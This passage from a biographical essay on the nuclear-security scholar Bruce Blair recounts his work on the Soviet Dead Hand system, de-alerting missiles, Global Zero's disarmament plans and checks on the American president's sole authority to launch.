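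A *New York Times* story carried by the Roanoke Times (1993) quoted American intelligence analysts who thought it unlikely but possible that the system existed. But Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Soviet military who had advised the CIA, found the report "quite credible" and said that many of the pieces were already known. Blair was right about the system and most of its parts, but "automatically" was too strong. He changed it to "quasi-automatic" in his paper for the congressional commission. That is fairer, though outsiders still do not know how much freedom the bunker's officers would have had.

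Von Hippel argues that the Dead Hand is less of a hair trigger than launch on warning, because it needs nuclear explosions on Russian soil and a false radar report would not be enough. It could also make leaders more patient. If they were unsure about an alarm, they could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if they were killed. Thompson (2009), a journalist who interviewed Yarynich, calls this a "self-deterrent". The protection was not complete, since an accidental or terrorist explosion might coincide with a break in communications. Even so, von Hippel has the better argument, because the system needed an order from the general staff and two separate signs of an attack.

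The United States also guarded against decapitation through predelegation, which gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower signed letters granting this authority. According to Blair's 2014 review, Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked the letters, and General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, believed he could order a launch if he lost contact with the president.

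Blair found that predelegation lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumed that it continued. Commanders could use their authority after confirmed nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the president and his successors, nearly the same conditions that triggered the Dead Hand. Predelegation also required the military to distribute launch and unlock codes widely, which increased the danger of unauthorized use. Blair wanted presidents to revoke the commanders' authority. He recognized that this would change the basic character of the American posture, because a strike on Washington might then leave nobody able to order retaliation.

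### Taking missiles off alert

Blair's remedy for both launch on warning and unauthorized launches was de-alerting, which means changing weapons or procedures so that a launch takes hours or longer instead of minutes. In *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* he proposed that every nuclear state de-alert all its weapons. The "zero" in the book's title refers to the number of weapons ready for immediate launch, rather than the number in existence, which is what it refers to in the name of his later organization, Global Zero.

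President George H. W. Bush set a precedent in September 1991 when, on Butler's advice, he took the bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. A week later Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. Bush's measures took only a few days to carry out. Yet six years later, Blair and colleagues estimated that the two countries could still fire more than 5,000 warheads at each other within half an hour.

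The measures that Blair discussed in his book, his commission paper and the 1997 article differ greatly in how much time they would add:

| Measure | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Aim the missiles at the ocean, or clear their targets, as Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1994 | Seconds |
| Disable the launchers of truck-mounted missiles | At least a few hours |
| Keep submarines at sea on "modified alert", with launch preparations unfinished | About 18 hours |
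| Shut off power to missiles in their silos | Probably three or four days |
| Remove the warheads and store them | Weeks, or more than four years for the whole Minuteman force |

Blair dismissed the 1994 agreement as symbolic because crews could reload the targets in seconds, and a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its wartime target.

He and his co-authors wanted the United States to move first because it had the stronger forces and the more reliable command system. Maintenance crews would pin open the ignition switches of the Minuteman III missiles, so somebody would have to enter each silo before a launch. The Air Force would put the warheads of its 50 MX missiles, which carried ten each, into storage. The Navy would replace its most powerful submarine warheads with weaker ones and keep submarines at least 24 hours from being ready to fire. Removing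 the weapons best able to destroy Russian silos was meant to give Moscow less reason to launch on warning. Six American submarines would stay hidden at sea. With 24 missiles each and four warheads per missile, they would carry 576 warheads, each able to destroy the center of a large city.

In a 1998 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Blair, the physician Lachlan Forrow and others estimated the harm if a single Russian submarine launched missiles at the United States by mistake. They calculated that firestorms in eight cities would kill about 6.8 million people, and that fallout would probably expose millions more to dangerous radiation. They did not estimate how likely such a launch was.

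### The critics

The 1997 article drew supporting editorials and strong opposition. The *Wall Street Journal* published an editorial called "Stay on Alert" and, on the same day, an article by Kathleen Bailey of the Livermore weapons laboratory, "'De-alerting' Nukes Would Imperil U.S. Security".

Critics of de-alerting commonly warn of a race to re-alert. If a crisis began after both countries had disabled their missiles, each would fear that the other had already started repairs, and the first to finish could attack an enemy that could not yet fire back. Both would therefore start early, and each would mistake the other's repairs for preparations to attack.

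Blair's answer was to leave each side with enough hidden weapons that winning a race to put missiles back on alert would gain it nothing. American submarines met this condition well, but Russia's forces were much less secure because Russia usually had only two missile submarines at sea. It also helps if the missiles take a long time to restore. The Air Force estimated that it would need more than four years to put three warheads back on each of 500 Minuteman missiles, or about one warhead a day. At that rate, a month's head start would restore only about ten missiles. Pinning a switch open offers much less protection because a crew could close it in a single visit.

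In *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (2011), Blair, Yarynich and three colleagues tested the idea with computer simulations of nuclear exchanges in which chance affected the outcome. They concluded that the United States and Russia could still deter each other with smaller forces kept off alert, provided missile defenses remained limited. This result is evidence against the claim that any race to put missiles back on alert must be unstable, though it doesn't show how frightened leaders would behave in one.

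Verification is harder for some weapons than for others. Satellites can count submarines in port, and inspectors could check silos under the existing arms treaty. Blair and colleagues also suggested electronic seals that would reveal whether anyone had put back a removed part. But they conceded that neither country could check the other's submarines at sea without elaborate new arrangements. In the 1995 book Blair had gone further, admitting that the most radical schemes lacked workable designs for weapons that would be slow to launch and open to inspection, yet able to survive an attack and return to service afterwards.

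Podvig (2006) objected to partial measures in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*. He argued that cutting each side's alert force to about 500 warheads would not reduce the danger, because Russia's forces would remain nearly as vulnerable to a first strike. His objection is a serious problem for the compromise Blair and his co-authors were prepared to accept, in which each country would keep perhaps hundreds of warheads on alert until Britain, France and China joined. It does not apply to their full proposal, which would leave no missiles on alert.

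General Eugene Habiger, then head of Strategic Command, invited Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel to Omaha for two days to set them straight. Von Hippel enjoyed hearing Habiger debate Blair, and recalls that the general seated Blair in his own command chair, perhaps in mock respect. Feiveson asked their escort, a former submarine commander, whether he would have launched his missiles if ordered to. The officer said he would first have put up an antenna to find out whether baseball games were still being played. Habiger heard about this and had him stand at attention the next morning and answer again. He said, "I would launch, yes sir!"

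In 1999 Blair received a MacArthur Fellowship. The MacArthur Foundation called him the leading American advocate of taking nuclear weapons off alert and credited him with showing that missile command was vulnerable to human and technical error.

The government continued to reject Blair's description of its forces. In 2007 Christina Rocca, the American disarmament ambassador in Geneva, denied that they were on "hair-trigger" alert. Blair replied that both countries' command systems were still "geared to launch on warning" and that a president would be "going to war by checklist". Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, shared his concern about how the system would perform under stress but was not sure the phrase "hair-trigger" helped. It conflates how quickly a weapon fires with how easily it goes off by accident. Blair had good evidence that American missiles could fire quickly, but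 calling them "hair-trigger" assumed that they could also easily go off by mistake, which was the point in dispute.

George W. Bush criticized the high alert level as a candidate, and Barack Obama promised to end it, but neither ended it as president. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 about 2,100 warheads on ballistic missiles were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. That is less than half the number Blair and his colleagues counted in 1997, but the United States still keeps its Minuteman missiles ready to launch within minutes.

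## Global Zero and the president's power to order a launch

In 2000 Blair left Brookings to run the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group that Rear Admiral Gene La Rocque founded in 1972 with help from other retired officers. The officers believed the Pentagon wasted money and relied too much on force, according to Citizendium's *Center for Defense Information*. The center took no money from the government or the defense industry.

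Blair also led the World Security Institute, which he most likely formed by adding new divisions to the existing center and renaming the whole. Accounts differ on whether he founded it. The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs says he created the institute with the money from his MacArthur Fellowship, and Pugwash calls him its founder. But the center, which became one of the institute's divisions, was 28 years old when he arrived, and in January 2005 the MacArthur Foundation still gave his title as president of the center.

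Most of the institute's additions were in journalism. Blair helped establish the Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting, which pays for reporters to travel to neglected stories. The institute also published independent news and opinion about the United States for foreign readers in Chinese (*Washington Observer*), Persian (*Washington Prism*), Russian (*Washington ProFile*) and Arabic (*Taqrir Washington*). Blair was an executive producer of *Countdown to Zero*, a documentary about the nuclear threat. Its promoters held screenings at the United Nations and the CIA, according to The Simons Foundation Canada's *Global Zero*.

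By its last years, the institute devoted more than 90 percent of its operations to Global Zero. In 2012 Global Zero became independent, and the Center for Defense Information merged with the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

### The plan for zero

Global Zero began in the autumn of 2006, when Matt Brown was looking for support for a new disarmament movement and people told him to talk to Blair. Sleight (2023) recalls in *Remarks for the inaugural Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* that Brown understood grassroots politics and Blair supplied the policy expertise. They spent two years visiting capitals to recruit former officials and commanders, and about 100 public figures launched the movement in Paris in December 2008. It later had 300 prominent supporters. Getting the public interested was harder, and Sleight, who joined the staff in 2013, compared it to pushing a boulder uphill.

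In 2009 a Global Zero commission published a timetable for eliminating every nuclear weapon:

| Years | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010–13 | The United States and Russia agree to cut to 1,000 warheads each, counting those in storage |
| 2014–18 | They agree to cut to 500 each by 2021, provided the other nuclear states freeze their arsenals and then reduce them in proportion |
| 2019–23 | All nuclear-capable states negotiate and sign an agreement to go to zero |
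| 2024–30 | They dismantle the remaining warheads under inspection |

The commission noted that the plan required destroying about 20,000 warheads in twenty years, half as many as the United States and Russia had destroyed in the previous twenty. This comparison makes the plan look easier than it was, because the earlier cuts had left both countries with thousands of warheads and neither had needed to consider whether it could give up all of them. The two countries never agreed on even the plan's first step. Their New START treaty of April 2010 limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not limit stored or tactical weapons.

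*Smaller and Safer* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2010) made the military case for the early stages. The planners behind New START had assumed that each country must be able to retaliate against 150 to 300 urban targets. Blair and his co-authors, three of them retired Russian officers, thought the certain loss of ten cities would deter an attack. They proposed that each country's single-warhead silo missiles should take hours to prepare for launch, and its submarines, mobile missiles and other forces should take weeks or months.

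A country that secretly prepared its silo missiles and fired them at the other country's silos would use up more warheads than it destroyed. For example, with invented numbers, if it fired 100 missiles at 100 silos and each had an 80 percent chance of success, it would have spent 100 missiles and the victim would have about 20 left to fire at cities. The simulations gave the same general result with 1,000 or even 500 warheads on each side. With 1,000 each, the result held as long as neither country deployed more than 100 advanced missile interceptors.

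### Why eliminate them all?

Blair's reasons for going from a deterrent of 500 warheads to zero were proliferation and terrorism. *In Support of Zero*, which he wrote with Brown and Burt, argued that the benefits nuclear weapons had brought during the Cold War were fading while the dangers grew. They thought the real alternative to elimination was a world with more than 20 nuclear powers, some of them too weak to keep their weapons out of terrorists' hands.

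They were replying to Josef Joffe, editor of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, and the political scientist James Davis, who had attacked the campaign in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2011. Joffe and Davis argued that countries build nuclear weapons mainly because of their neighbors. American and Russian arsenals had shrunk by about 70 percent, but North Korea and Iran had continued their nuclear programs. Blair and his co-authors answered that they wanted a coalition of great powers, all committed to zero, with the economic and military strength to enforce it, and had never expected anyone to disarm because of a good example. Joffe and Davis asked where such a coalition had been when Japan invaded Manchuria, or when North Korea built its bomb. Joffe and Davis had the stronger argument, because Blair's side described what a united coalition could do but not how rivals would come to form one.

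Blair argued more convincingly about the danger of small arsenals. Joffe and Davis warned that a country can destroy ten missiles in a surprise attack more easily than a thousand, so shrinking arsenals would tempt both sides to strike first. Blair and his co-authors replied that safety depends on how well a country hides its weapons and protects its command system. American fears of a Soviet first strike had deepened in the 1980s, even though the two countries then had more than 70,000 weapons between them. Joffe and Davis dismissed those fears as election propaganda. Even so, a few hundred warheads on hidden submarines are plainly harder to destroy than a larger number in known silos. The reply is convincing for an arsenal of 500 warheads but much less so for the last ten.

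The two sides also disagreed about what would happen after the last weapon was gone. Joffe and Davis, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, expected former nuclear powers to stay ready to rebuild, so that in any crisis the first to finish a few bombs could threaten the rest. Blair and his co-authors thought that a country that cheated would face others that could also rebuild, and that inspectors would catch it early. They pointed out that no country had ever produced enough material for a bomb before foreign intelligence noticed. But their examples included India and Pakistan, which got the bomb even though American intelligence was tracking them. Countries would have to act on what inspectors found, and that again depends on the coalition.

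### Nine hundred warheads

In May 2012 another Global Zero commission proposed an American nuclear force for 2022. General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, chaired it, and its members included Chuck Hagel, who became defense secretary the next year. Blair was not a commissioner, but Pugwash describes him as the principal author of Global Zero's policy reports.

The commission wanted 900 warheads in all, about 80 percent fewer than the United States had. Half would be deployed, with 360 on ten submarines and 90 on 18 B-2 bombers, and the other 450 would be in reserve. The deployed warheads would need 24 to 72 hours to be ready for launch. All land-based missiles and tactical nuclear weapons would be eliminated, according to Arms Control Today's *Former STRATCOM Head Calls for Cuts*. Six submarines with 270 warheads would normally be at sea. The commission chose 270 because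 Russian sources thought a decapitating strike on Russia would take 300 warheads.

Cartwright and the diplomat Thomas Pickering defended the plan before a Senate subcommittee in July, in testimony printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Examining the Proper Size of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2013). They argued that Minuteman missiles were useful only against Russia, because they would have to cross Russian territory to reach China, North Korea or Iran. Cartwright stressed that the United States should make the cuts together with Russia. He and Pickering estimated that the plan would save about $120 billion, but Cartwright conceded that most of this was money the government had not yet spent.

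Serving commanders rejected the central proposal. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said the country had land-based missiles "so that an adversary has to strike the homeland." He reasoned that an enemy could not disarm the United States without a huge nuclear attack on American soil, which it would hardly dare to launch. Cartwright and Pickering replied that the best deterrent would ensure that nobody ever struck the homeland. That does not answer Schwartz's point that hundreds of silos make an enemy less willing to attack. A better answer is that the submarines at sea are safe from such an attack.

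General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, did not mention the report in a speech two weeks after its release. In *Discussion on the Future of U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Kehler (2012) said the "triad" of submarines, land-based missiles and bombers "continues to serve us well". He was less rigid that summer, saying the triad was not "a theological argument" for him and might not suit the future, as Arms Control Today's *Cartwright Urges Nuclear Spending Cuts* reported.

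Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Zero Deterrent?* objected that the proposed force was too small for the commission's own target list. The list assigned 325 warheads to Russia's weapons of mass destruction alone, more than the 270 that would normally be at sea. The commission could have met the objection by dropping those targets, and Blair later dropped them.

### The deterrence-only posture

Blair joined Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security in 2013 and continued to lead Global Zero from there. He had served since 2011 on the International Security Advisory Board, which advised the secretary of state on arms control. He also created the Nuclear Crisis Group, about 20 former officials who watched for confrontations between nuclear states and were ready to suggest ways to calm them.

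His main work at Princeton was an alternative to the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy. In *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018) proposed a "deterrence-only" posture, in which nuclear forces serve only to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States would never use nuclear weapons first, would not aim at an enemy's nuclear forces even in retaliation, and would not launch on warning. Its targets would be leadership facilities and the economy, including banks, railways, refineries and power plants. These targets stay in place, so a president would not need to hit them quickly.

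The review went further than the 2012 commission in some ways but kept more warheads:

| | 2012 commission | 2018 review |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 10 | 5 |
| Bombers | 18 | 40, in reserve |
| Land-based missiles | None | None |
| Deployed warheads | 450 | 640 |
| Reserve warheads | 450 | 450 |
| Enemy nuclear forces as targets | Yes | No |
| Would the US wait for Russia? | Yes | No |

The deterrence-only posture would remove all 400 Minuteman missiles and the tactical weapons that fighter aircraft carry. It would cancel seven of the twelve planned submarines and most of the planned force of 175 bombers. The review's figure of roughly 650 warheads for the resulting arsenal excludes the 450 in storage for the reserve bombers. Including them brings the total to about 1,090.

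Blair and his co-authors counted 445 targets and assumed that conventional and cyber weapons could deal with 30 percent of them, leaving about 312 for nuclear warheads. Three submarines at sea, with 16 missiles each and eight warheads per missile, would carry 384 warheads. If an enemy sank one submarine, the other two would have 256, about 56 too few to cover the remaining targets. Those warheads could still destroy much of any country, so the shortfall matters more for target planning than for deterrence. The larger risk is a breakthrough in finding submarines, which is why Blair and his co-authors proposed keeping bombers in reserve.

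The choice of targets is harder to defend. Elsewhere that year, Blair wrote that it was "a stretch indeed" to reconcile American war plans with the laws of war, because many hundreds of their targets were inside cities. He estimated that the plans included 250 economic and 200 leadership targets in Russia, largely in cities, with about 100 in greater Moscow. His own posture would keep these kinds of target. Replacing some nuclear strikes with conventional ones would reduce deaths, but the posture would still deter by threatening urban areas.

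The review interested Adam Smith, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and led to a hearing of the committee. Sleight said it also helped a campaign for no first use, though she acknowledged that American policy had not changed.

### From warning to launch

A safer force would take years to build. Meanwhile one person could order the existing weapons to launch. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, set out the procedure and its times. If sensors reported an attack, the main steps would be:

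| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Warning crews in Colorado and Nebraska assess the satellite and radar reports | Up to 3 minutes |
| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options | As little as 30 seconds |
| The president discusses the options and chooses one | 6 minutes or less |
| The Pentagon war room checks the president's identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit" | A few seconds |
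| The war room writes the order and sends it to the crews | About 2 minutes |
| Minuteman crews check the order and launch | A little over 1 minute |

The steps take about 13 minutes in total, not counting the time needed to get everyone on the telephone. That leaves almost no time to spare if the missiles come from a nearby submarine. Blair estimated the six minutes for a decision based on some high-threat situations, and he gave no source for the figure. Cartwright and Pickering had told the Senate that a president would have 12 minutes at most.

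Blair used the word "jamming" for the pressure on a president to launch. His example was Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who received a call one night reporting 220 Soviet missiles on their way, then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Blair dated the episode to 1979 in this article and to June 1980 in his reply to Joffe and Davis. The later date fits better, because in both accounts he attributed the false alarm to a faulty computer chip, and the chip failed in 1980.

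A president could also start the procedure with no attack under way. The military aide who carries the "football", a briefcase of war plans, could set up the emergency conference at any hour. Advisers might join too late or not at all. Blair wrote that in some exercises and real incidents none of them checked in, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Those on the call could argue, but the president would not need anyone's consent. The defense secretary does not confirm the order, contrary to a common belief.

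The president's code only confirms the president's identity. The war room holds the codes that unlock and launch the weapons, and it sends them directly to the crews. Strategic Command would receive the order at the same time as the crews, and any attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late. As many as 400 Minuteman missiles could be in flight within five minutes of the president's decision.

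An attack on North Korea would be slower because it would rely on submarines, which need about 15 minutes to fire, and bombers, which need about eight hours to fly there. If forces had not already been put on higher alert, the submarines would surface to confirm the order before firing. That would leave a little time for someone to object, although no one has the right to do so under the procedure.

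### Who could stop a president?

Blair did not want generals to share the power to launch, because he considered civilian control essential. He looked for ways to restrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first for no good reason, and found weaknesses in all of them:

| Reform | What it would do | Blair's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| No first use | Commit the United States never to start a nuclear war | A declaration needs a law and new war plans behind it |
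| Markey-Lieu bill | Require Congress to declare war and specifically authorize a first strike | Congress might act too slowly if an attack were imminent, and a president who had its approval could still misuse it later |
| Added officials | Have the defense secretary confirm that an order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal | The attorney general might become a rubber stamp, and Congress may lack the power to impose the change |
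| Refusal of illegal orders | Rely on officers to disobey | Commanders might be unable to stop the order, and would probably defer to the president about what is legal |

He most strongly favored a no-first-use policy. A law against first use would not physically stop a launch, but a president who broke it would risk impeachment. If the military took the policy seriously, it would also rewrite its plans, making a sudden first strike harder.

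The proposal by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would still have let the president respond alone to a confirmed nuclear attack. Blair worried that getting approval from Congress would take too long if a country such as North Korea seemed certain to launch within hours. His more serious objection was that a war can last for years, and permission Congress gave in the first week would still be in force after circumstances, or the president's state of mind, had changed.

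The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed adding the officials, and Blair considered their proposal one of the strongest of its kind. It would also protect against hackers. Blair feared that an intruder could forge a presidential order and the codes that authenticated it. In 1977 he and Brewer had described how two disloyal officers in bunkers could do the same. A defense secretary who had to confirm the order might expose the forgery, but only by reaching the president through a channel the intruder did not control. By Blair's own account, however, advisers often fail to join the emergency calls in time, so a president facing a real emergency might be unable to reach the two officials whose consent the law would require.

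Kehler, by then retired, and General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command in 2017, had both assured the public that the military would not obey an illegal order. Blair was unconvinced, because neither had explained what would make an order illegal, and a legal order could still be a catastrophe. If officers got used to refusing presidents, civilian control of the weapons would also weaken. He considered the Twenty-fifth Amendment, under which the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can remove a president's powers, but thought it would usually be too slow.

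These reforms deal mainly with first use, so they would do little to help a president facing a false alarm. To address that danger, Blair favored a posture that would let a president wait. He told Jacobson that he had briefed about 30 members of Congress on the launch procedure. But he was pessimistic about reform, partly because even some Democrats thought uncertainty about American first use helped deter attacks.

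### After 2020

Blair died in July 2020 after a severe stroke. *In Remembrance of Bruce Blair* (Potter, 2020) calls him "a master fundraiser, publicist, activist, and scholar." In Brookings' *Bruce Blair, a driven man and a giant in the field*, a former colleague admired his ambition but thought Global Zero's impatience sometimes conflicted with what was attainable.

Princeton held the first Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture on 17 November 2023, with Sleight and Frank von Hippel as speakers. Sleight explained why Global Zero was closing down. She said long-time funders were leaving the field, and those who remained preferred to fund research and meetings rather than the daily work of keeping a movement together. She also admitted that the staff had sometimes failed to keep 300 prominent supporters and a bold public campaign in agreement. Global Zero suspended its operations indefinitely at the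 end of 2023, blaming "a challenging year of financial uncertainty and stress".

Congress has not passed the Markey-Lieu bill or put another official in the chain of command. In 2025 the president could still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.
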